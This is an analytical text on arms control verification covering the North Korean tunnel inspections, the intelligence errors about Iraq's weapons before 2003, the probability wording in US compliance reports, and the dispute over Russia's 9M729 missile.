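The inspectors could not tell what North Korea meant to do with the tunnels. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that construction had not reached the stage at which any relevant equipment would be expected, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). Empty tunnels were therefore no surprise even if North Korea had nuclear plans for them, and the case against such plans rested mainly on the layout, so the Americans had insisted on a right to return. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reported that a second team went in May 2000 and found the tunnels still empty and unfinished.

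### The price of access

According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), Rubin said that American negotiators had rejected the demand for $300 million. They agreed instead to a project to improve potato harvests in North Korea, which was suffering from famine. On 17 May, the day before the inspectors arrived, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced 400,000 tons of food aid. The administration insisted that food was "not linked to political issues", but its officials clearly connected the two when speaking on background, according to the Arms Control Association.

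NTI says that North Korea accepted food instead of cash and received 600,000 tons after the inspection, worth about $300 million, the sum it had originally demanded. That figure overstates the price of access if the United States would have given 500,000 tons without the visit, as it had the year before. In that case, the visit added about 100,000 tons, worth $50 million at the same valuation.

Paying a state that turns out to be innocent can be sensible, because it makes compliance more attractive. In Avenhaus's inspection game with a weak signal and a light penalty, full compensation for false alarms would lower the false alarm probability needed for deterrence from 19% to 16%. But the game assumes that the state cannot set off alarms on purpose. If governments could count on food or cash for letting inspectors into an empty tunnel, some would have a reason to dig suspicious ones. This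 may be one reason Washington refused to name a price for access.

### After the visits

Albright defended the deal, saying it let the United States check the site's future use as well as its present state. North Korea's news agency replied that an "empty tunnel" had put the United States "in an embarrassing position". Relations nevertheless improved for a time. The two governments had reaffirmed the 1994 agreement "in its entirety" in their *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999), and William Perry, President Clinton's envoy, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the inspectors left.

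On balance, the visits probably helped the agreement, since an unresolved suspicion about a secret reactor would have strengthened those in Washington who wanted to end the agreement. The visits did not address its other problems. At the end of 1998, the American-led consortium that supplied the fuel oil was 109,000 tons behind on its yearly delivery of 500,000 tons.

Sokolski had also warned that North Korea was reportedly enriching uranium with centrifuges, and that the Pentagon had picked out 12 other sites it wanted to see. Inspectors in Iraq faced the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they learned little about one building by clearing another. The Agreed Framework broke down after October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon.

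## Iraq from the missed programme of 1991 to the mistaken accusation of 2003

Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors and intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments accused Iraq of having weapons that it had destroyed more than a decade earlier. The second error grew partly out of the first, because analysts who had underestimated Iraq were determined not to do so again.

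### What inspectors missed before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared, but the inspectors' job did not include searching for secret plants. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) noted that parts of the secret programme were close to research sites under IAEA safeguards.

Intelligence agencies did little better. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium and was much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. They had also estimated Iraq's stock of biological agents at up to 1,000 litres. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made 30,165 litres, after the defection of Hussein Kamil, who had run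 its weapons programmes. These figures come from the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led.

Analysts reasonably concluded from this that silence from their sources meant little. Suppose they thought it 50% likely that Iraq had a secret programme, and their false alarm probability was 5%. If they had a 90% chance of detecting such a programme, silence should lower their estimate to about 10%. If they had only a 10% chance, silence should lower the estimate only to 49%.

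Some analysts went further and came close to treating a lack of evidence as a sign of hidden weapons, as Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy had done with Soviet missiles. The CIA told one senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that Iraq's mobile germ factories were "well hidden".

For most of the 1990s the agencies were still fairly cautious. They believed that Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear programme, but as late as December 2000 they had seen no major steps towards doing so. They had lost their best source of information in 1998, when the UN inspectors left after Iraq stopped cooperating.

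The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, was far more definite. Most of the agencies now said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon within the decade. The estimate also said that Iraq had biological weapons and probably 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found that all these claims were wrong.

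### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department.

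The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would also have made poor centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough uranium for one weapon a year, and a prototype it had built before 1991 was four to five times as productive.

The CIA relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

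Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them in one. They should have compared how likely the purchase was if Iraq wanted rockets with how likely it was if Iraq wanted centrifuges. A country that makes rockets will buy tubes that fit them exactly, while a country that wants centrifuges has little reason to choose that size. The CIA answered that the rockets were a "cover story". Iraq had lied often enough to make this possible, but the argument treated evidence for rockets as evidence for centrifuges, so no discovery about the tubes could count against the accusation.

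The best argument for the CIA's view was that Iraq had demanded more precise tubes than a rocket seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group found a plausible reason. Engineers under pressure to improve inaccurate rockets had tightened the specifications without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. Some oddities remained, since Iraq was also accepting cruder, domestically made tubes shortly before the war, but the group found no sign of a centrifuge designed around the more precise ones.

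The Energy Department's dissent was weaker than it looked. The department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but agreed that Iraq had restarted one, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports about African uranium, among other things. One of its analysts denied any political pressure but conceded that, before the war, the department had not wanted to say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

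### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask about it. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But he recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to expand trade, and he had taken this to mean uranium.

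That October, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. State Department analysts soon had serious doubts about them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush cited a British finding that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

The IAEA received copies of the documents in February and immediately recognized them as forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations "unfounded", as The Independent reported. Four days later a CIA memorandum, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), accepted his conclusion about the documents and added that the United States had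 expressed concern about their authenticity when handing them over.

Lord Butler's British review of 2004 still considered the British claim well founded, because separate intelligence suggested that an Iraqi envoy had gone to Niger in 1999 to seek uranium. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme told the Iraq Survey Group that the envoy had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. He had an interest in saying so, but the group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It did find a record that the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had turned down uranium offered by a Ugandan businessman in 2001, saying that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions.

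### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let the Americans question him themselves. It passed his statements to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable.

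The 2002 estimate cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. One of them later retracted his statement. Another, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was already known to be a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again.

A hundred reports from one person should count for much less than reports from a hundred independent sources. Suppose a source of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 3. One report would raise a probability of 50% to 75%, and reports from four independent sources would raise it to 99%. If one source tells the same story a hundred times, the probability should stay near 75%.

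There were several warnings about Curveball. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which believed much of his story, said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a representative of the service questioning him privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing things, and warned that the service would deny this if asked.

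In December a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his account was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst won the argument, although an engineer inventing a story could also have supplied technical detail. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, unaware of these doubts.

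UN inspectors looked for the mobile laboratories and found none. In May 2003 the CIA announced that troops had discovered two probable ones, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that these trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

### How a gap in the records became a stockpile

The case for hidden chemical weapons began with a calculation much like the one for missing plutonium:

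unaccounted for = estimated production − recorded use − verified destruction

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed large numbers of undeclared weapons but kept too few records to prove it later. Its accounts were therefore certain to have a gap, whether it had kept some weapons or destroyed them all without proper records. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the gap was no evidence for a hidden stock over undocumented destruction.

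Even honest efforts to close such a gap could fail. Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs built for biological agents, and in 2003 it dug up the site while UN inspectors watched. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, this and an earlier excavation accounted for 128 of them. The remaining 29 might have been in pieces too small to identify or stored in a warehouse, and inspectors could not determine which by calculation.

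In 1999 analysts put Iraq's chemical weapons stock at 10 to 100 tons. The 2002 estimate raised this to 100 to 500 tons and said that Iraq had added much of it in the past year. The increase rested mainly on satellite photographs of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts took the trucks as a sign that chemical weapons were present, inferred from the number of trucks that the army already had the weapons, and concluded from this that production had restarted. If each step was 80% likely to be right, the conclusion was only 51% likely.

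The number of trucks in the photographs was also misleading, because American satellites began photographing suspected sites much more often in March 2002 and some analysts did not realize this. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, ten photographs will show it about once and thirty will show it about three times, even though the traffic has not changed. After the war, the American government's imagery specialists re-examined one of the most suspicious depots and concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

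Analysts also treated one claim as evidence for another. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. Curveball's reports then convinced them that Iraq was hiding biological weapons and so was probably hiding chemical ones too.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had conflicting aims, which would explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors even if it had nothing to hide. He needed to convince the United Nations that he had disarmed, so that it would lift the sanctions that were ruining the economy. But he also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s, to believe that he still had chemical weapons. Only a handful of people knew that he had none, and his generals were surprised when he told them so in late 2002.

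In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that Iraq had another reason to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, which was its fear that the United States would use the findings to overthrow Saddam. In their view, any arms control agreement needs enough openness to show compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. They argue that no level of openness met both conditions for Iraq.

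The two explanations are compatible, and both mean that obstruction was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it seemed. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, however, the inspector can miss a violation but never see one that did not happen. The model can explain why inspections failed to reassure Washington, but it cannot represent misleading evidence of a violation, such as the tubes.

Iraq gained little by releasing a large cache of documents after Kamil's defection in 1995. The disclosures were largely true, but they proved that its earlier declarations had been false, so inspectors understandably suspected that Iraq had more to disclose.

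### The inspectors return

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Inspectors worked there from 27 November until 18 March 2003. The IAEA covered nuclear questions, and UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

| | Inspections | Sites | Sites not inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
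| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA | 237 | 148 | 27 |

The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* puts the combined total at more than 500 sites. The inspectors found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles violated the 150-kilometre range limit, and supervised the destruction of 72 of them. They also found some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpile.

On 7 March, Blix and ElBaradei gave their last reports before the war. According to the United Nations (2003), ElBaradei said that the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme, and that industrial capacity at most Iraqi sites had declined substantially over the previous four years. Blix was more guarded. He reported no evidence of mobile laboratories or underground factories, and said that Iraqi cooperation had accelerated since the end of January. But this was not the "immediate" cooperation that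 the Council required, and many old questions about anthrax and nerve gas remained open. He said that resolving them would take "months", rather than weeks or years.

These results should have considerably lowered the probability of a nuclear programme, because enriching uranium takes large buildings, special equipment and many skilled people. If officials had begun 80% sure that a programme existed, and the inspections had a 75% chance of finding it, finding nothing should have left them only 50% sure. A few tons of nerve gas would be much easier to hide, so the same inspections were weaker evidence about chemical weapons.

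Powell replied that Iraq had made its limited progress only because a large army stood on its borders. He may well have been right, but this did not make the weapons more likely to exist. The United States also held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. That was a fair reading of Iraq's legal obligations, but the WMD Commission found that analysts had applied the same rule when judging the facts. They required proof that Iraq had no weapons, and when Iraq did not supply it, they came to see that failure as proof that the weapons existed.

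### How the doubts disappeared

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies admitted that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but this warning came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Staff also prepared a public paper alongside the 90-page secret estimate. When they tried to make the two consistent, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the secret estimate's summary.

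The president's daily briefings were worse, according to the commission. Their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text, and repeated items from the same source looked like fresh confirmation. Powell spent days removing doubtful material from his speech, but he left in claims that nobody had told him were doubtful.

Butler found that the British government's public dossier of September 2002 had also not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough. In 2016, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

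### Honest error, low threshold or a decision already made

The WMD Commission considered the affair an honest error by the intelligence agencies. It questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them denied that political pressure had changed their judgements. Other countries' services had also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the services had shared many of the same reports without revealing their sources. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission's statement that it was "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

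Others think that officials deliberately lowered the threshold after the attacks of September 2001. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that she did not want the "smoking gun" to be "a mushroom cloud". By O'Neill's rule for accusations, a government that considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a false accusation should accuse once it is more than 1% sure. The analysts told the commission that they too had leaned towards the worst case, because American troops might soon face these weapons. The estimate did not mention this, so readers could not see that the measurement included a safety margin, as with the half-corrected yields of Soviet tests.

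As with yellow rain and the Yinhe, a low threshold could justify demanding access but not overstating the evidence. It was a much weaker justification for war, because attacking a state that has complied does far more harm than accusing it.

Critics say that leaders had already decided on war and wanted evidence for it. According to the minutes of a July 2002 meeting of British ministers and officials, the head of British foreign intelligence, just back from Washington, reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The White House had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May, but the agencies began the secret estimate only in September, after a senator requested it. A Senate committee reported in 2008 that leaders' statements about Iraq's weapons had mostly matched the intelligence but left out the disagreements within it.

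These explanations apply to different people. Good evidence shows that the analysts believed their conclusions, and their mistakes are enough to explain the October estimate. Those mistakes do not explain why the United States invaded less than two weeks after Blix had asked for months more of inspections. Keeping an army in the Gulf through the summer would have been difficult and expensive, but inspectors were already testing the charges, and their findings were undermining the nuclear ones.

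### The cost in lives and trust

The war and the violence that followed killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, far more deaths than any other false accusation in arms control has led to.

The WMD Commission predicted in 2005 that the damage to American credibility would take years to repair. The clearest later evidence comes from Britain, where Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons in August 2013 to support military action against Syria in principle, after a chemical attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned "the well of public opinion", and he lost the vote by 285 to 272. UN investigators soon confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Many members of parliament had other objections, including doubts about what military action would achieve, but the margin was only 13 votes, so the memory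 of Iraq could easily have decided the result.

It is harder to show that the Iraq error affected judgements about Iran. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, and some critics suspected them of overcorrecting for Iraq. But the IAEA later reached a broadly similar conclusion about when Iran's organized effort had ended, so the agencies' judgement may simply have been sound.

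In February 2022 the United States warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council on 17 February that he knew some people doubted the warning because earlier intelligence had proved wrong. Russia invaded a week later.

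## Confidence language and standards of evidence in national compliance reports

When officials adapted the secret American estimate on Iraq for a public paper, they removed phrases such as "we assess", and readers could no longer tell how unsure the analysts were. The US government faces the same difficulty whenever it reports to Congress on whether other states are keeping their arms control agreements. It has to summarize a mass of secret evidence in a few public words, such as "violation" or "concerns", without misleading anyone about how sure it is.

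### Who has to agree

President Reagan sent Congress the first of these reports in January 1984, and it covered only the Soviet Union. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires a report by 15 April each year that also covers American conduct. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments* (2025), covering 2024, the department writes the text using facts from the intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree to it. The department must also consult the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but does not need their consent.

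These rules matter when agencies disagree. The Energy Department's nuclear experts were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but under these rules their department could not have blocked a mistaken finding.

The US government also judges its own compliance, and it found that it had kept all its obligations in 2024. It classed its refusal to give Russia data under the New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, as a lawful response to Russian violations. The State Department wrote that when other states raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviewed the matter "to confirm" that it had complied, wording that American officials would be unlikely to accept from another government.

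### From "almost certainly" to "concerns"

In 1984 Reagan told Congress without qualification that the Soviet Union had violated some agreements. He also said that it had "almost certainly" violated the treaty limiting missile defences, had "probably" violated two limits on long-range missiles and was "likely" to have exceeded the limit on nuclear tests. He did not explain how "probably" differed from "likely".

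The State Department now defines two main grades of finding. A "violation" is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding agreement. A "compliance concern" means that the United States has reason to believe a state may not have complied, but doubt about the facts or the law has prevented a determination. The department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance" for political promises that are not legally binding. It attaches no probabilities to these terms, and in the findings for 2024 the word "concern" covers a wide range of cases.

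| State and subject | Finding for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Russia, biological weapons | Violation: maintains an offensive programme |
| Iran, nuclear safeguards | Violation: failed to answer inspectors' questions or supply design information, but did not make a weapon |
| China, biological weapons | Concerns about toxin research; too little information to tell whether it eliminated its old programme |
| Burma, nuclear weapons | Evidence does not support a finding of violation; concerns about past work remain |
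| China and Russia, promises not to test nuclear weapons | No new issues in the public report; concerns remain |

A reader cannot tell from the grade alone whether a concern is almost a violation or little more than a complaint about secrecy. The grade also does not show whether officials are unsure of the facts or of what the treaty means.

The State Department believes that China's old programme lasted from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and says that no available information shows that China destroyed or converted what was left. Iraq was in a similar position after it destroyed weapons without keeping records. If China did the same, it may be unable to clear itself even if it wants to.

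Another phrase, "cannot certify", means only that the government lacks enough evidence of compliance. It appears in separate reports that the Senate required when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START. In January 2023, the government said it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START, after Russia had refused inspections. It has also used the phrase about China's compliance with the chemical weapons treaty, because of research on toxins and drugs with possible military uses. The phrase can therefore rest on an established fact, such as Russia's refusal, or on ambiguous activity, such as China's research.

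### What "high confidence" means

The scale that Defense Secretary Harold Brown described in 1979 did use numbers. As O'Neill reports, American intelligence had "high confidence" in its monitoring of a treaty limit if it had a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. "Low" confidence meant a chance of 10% to 50%, and "very low" meant a chance below 10%. These figures are the chance of detecting a violation if one occurs, not the chance that somebody has cheated.

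American analysts now use the word differently. After the failure over Iraq, the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analytic writing. The 2015 version ties words for likelihood to ranges of probability.

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
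| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, "confidence" refers to the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, or low confidence that an invasion is very likely. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

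The old and new meanings can conflict badly. A system that detects 95% of violations rates as "high confidence" on Brown's scale. But in the earlier example with a prior of 1%, an alarm from that system raised the probability of a violation to only 16%, which is "very unlikely" under the directive.

### What readers hear

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, discovered in 1951 that people can understand the same expression of likelihood very differently. His office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of attack.

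Defining the words does not help much if readers have to look them up. In an online experiment published in 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements containing the directive's terms and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Without guidance, the answers matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. Offering the full table in a separate window, or the range in a pop-up note, made no substantial difference.

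Even with the numbers in front of them, people misread about a third of the statements. Diplomats may read more carefully than the volunteers did, but Kent's colleagues were professionals and had written the phrase themselves. Compliance reports would be clearer if they gave ranges in the same way. Officials may object that a number suggests more precision than they have, but a wide range would avoid that, and readers have to supply their own number when a report gives only a word.

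### The twelve charges of 1987

A probability is useful only for a question of fact, and many compliance disputes are not about facts. In March 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of twelve violations or likely violations. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control treaties, published a reply to each charge. O'Neill compared the two documents and sorted the charges by what the sides disagreed about.

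| What was in dispute | Charges |
|---|---|
| The facts (6) | Mobile missile defences; the size of nuclear tests; the dismantling of certain bombers; yellow rain; chemical weapons in Afghanistan; the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak |
| The meaning of the treaty (2) | Whether a ban on "rapid" reloading of defensive missiles covered a new system; whether encoding missile test data "impedes" verification |
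| Both (2) | Whether the SS-25 missile could carry too much weight; whether an anti-aircraft missile had the "potential" to stop ballistic missiles |
| Neither (2) | The Krasnoyarsk radar; the operation of air and missile defences at the same time |

Both sides agreed that the radar was a violation. The last charge depended on a secret understanding between the two governments, so outsiders could not judge it.

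Better sensors could have helped with the six disputes of fact, but the meaning of "rapid" was a matter for negotiators. Soviet charges against the United States also included both disputes of fact, such as an alleged transfer of missile-defence parts abroad, and disputes over wording, such as whether new American radars in Greenland and Britain counted as permitted "modernization".

Compliance judgments also depended on the political outlook of those making them. SIPRI notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations judged Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, which limited long-range missiles, to be excellent, and that the Reagan administration rejected those verdicts on the same evidence. Honest differences in prior beliefs and in views of the stakes could explain part of this. But O'Neill thought that many items on such lists were rhetorical, and that opponents of arms control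 had sometimes made accusations in the hope of weakening the agreements.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In its July 2014 compliance report, the Obama administration stated that Russia had violated the treaty with a new cruise missile. It used the word "violation" without "likely" or "probable", but did not publish the missile's name or range, or when and where it was tested.

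American officials had first raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013. Russia called the charge baseless and complained that Washington would not say which missile it meant. In its 2017 report, the State Department listed the kinds of detail it had given Russia in private, including the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the manufacturers and the coordinates of the tests, but it did not publish the details themselves. Late that year Christopher Ford, an official on the National Security Council staff, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal.

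Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test could be legal by itself, because the treaty allowed states to test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, and it did not cover ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 km. Together, the tests revealed a forbidden weapon only if the same missile had flown in both, and the United States did not publish its evidence for this.

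America's allies in NATO moved towards the American view in stages.

| Date | NATO's position |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | A Russian missile system "raises serious concerns" |
| July 2018 | Without a credible Russian answer, a violation is the "most plausible assessment" |
| December 2018 | The 9M729 violates the treaty |

President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, so some allies may have hardened their wording to avoid a public split. In November, the Dutch government told its parliament that it could confirm the missile's development from its own intelligence. That is stronger support than another ally's agreement to a joint statement, although outsiders cannot tell how independent the Dutch evidence was of the American evidence.

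In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers and journalists near Moscow and gave its maximum range as 480 km. The United States and several allies stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish a missile's range. They were right, but Russia could equally reply that the United States was asking others to trust evidence it would not show. Russia also charged that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles banned by the treaty. The United States denied this and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, which Russia took as proof. The Pentagon said that the launchers in Romania had a different configuration.

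In October 2025 Reuters cited Ukraine's foreign minister as saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a military source as saying that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If so, the missile can now fly far beyond 480 km, which makes the original finding more credible. It does not quite prove the finding, because Russia was free to extend the missile's range once the treaty had ended.

### How inspectorates word their findings

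International inspectors are usually more cautious than governments, even about the same evidence. In 2022 the IAEA measured 302.7 kg of uranium from an Iranian laboratory and found a discrepancy with Iran's earlier declarations. Iran blamed measurement errors and changed its accounts, but the agency replied in May 2024 that such errors could not explain a gap of about 30 kg. That November the agency wrote that the matter "requires further consideration". The State Department listed the same unexplained gap among the failures that together amounted to a violation.

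The agency's legal standard is less lenient than this language suggests. Under its model safeguards agreement, its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, even if they have not proved that any has. The Director General therefore tends to write about what he cannot confirm. He said he could not give assurance that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful until Iran provided "technically credible explanations" for uranium particles at two undeclared places.

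On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said soon afterwards that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. His statement is consistent with the Board's finding, since a state can fail to account for its nuclear material without building a bomb. But a reader who saw only the word "non-compliance" could easily miss the difference.

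The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, uses "reasonable grounds", a standard common in international inquiries. In 2019 its fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in 2018. In 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town. The standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the OPCW gives no percentage for it.

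The Douma finding was disputed within the OPCW, where one engineer had judged in a leaked assessment that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. The later team examined that possibility and rejected it. The OPCW published its sample results and reasoning, so outsiders could at least follow the argument, which they could not do with the American finding on the 9M729.

### How sure is sure enough

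Criminal courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. If that means 95% certainty, O'Neill's rule for accusations implies that a false accusation is 19 times as bad as staying silent about a violation. Many civil courts decide on the balance of probability, which requires only slightly more than 50% certainty and implies that the two errors are equally bad.

The best argument for the stricter standard is that the government making the accusation also judges it. No independent court reviews an American compliance finding, and the government may want to leave the treaty anyway. A long list of charges is also more likely to contain an error. If a government is 80% sure of each of twelve independent charges, the probability that all are correct is 7%, and it should expect two or three to be wrong. At 95% each, the probability that all are correct rises to 54%.

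However, the suspected state controls most of the evidence and can hide it. In *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Dewey (1987) complained that analysts hesitated to call anything a violation without categorical proof, which satellites were unlikely to provide. A government that waited for such proof might never act, even as the other state deployed a banned weapon. Unlike a criminal conviction, an accusation may lead only to talks or a request for an inspection.

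These arguments support different standards of evidence for different steps. The United States could reasonably question Russia about its missile in 2013 on evidence too weak for a public charge, and it needed stronger evidence to leave the treaty in 2019 than to make the charge. SIPRI would also consider military significance, so that a government reacts quickly to a violation that could endanger it and more patiently to a technical breach. But none of these considerations should change the stated probability of a violation, just as a safety margin did not belong in the estimates of Soviet test yields.

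### Secret evidence

The annual reports have secret and top secret annexes, and some findings appear only there, so the government may have a charge that is missing from the public text. Neither the public edition of April 2025 nor the Pentagon's report on China that December contained an allegation of a Chinese nuclear test, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Two months later, Thomas DiNanno stated as fact that China had conducted a nuclear test in June 2020.

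In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Ford (2026) defends the charge. He and DiNanno had worked on the State Department's 2020 report, which listed year-round preparations, excavation and explosive containment chambers at the Lop Nur site and concluded only that they "raise concerns". Ford writes that those sentences were "all we had permission to say" and that the classified annex contained more. At the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the report for offering little evidence.

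Ford's account shows that officials can use mild wording in public even when their private case is stronger. It is less helpful for judging whether a test took place on 22 June 2020 because, by his dating, officials had drafted and cleared the report before that day. The annex therefore could not have described the event, and could at most have raised the prior probability of a test. Ford has also long argued that the United States should resume very small tests, and the charge would help to justify doing so.

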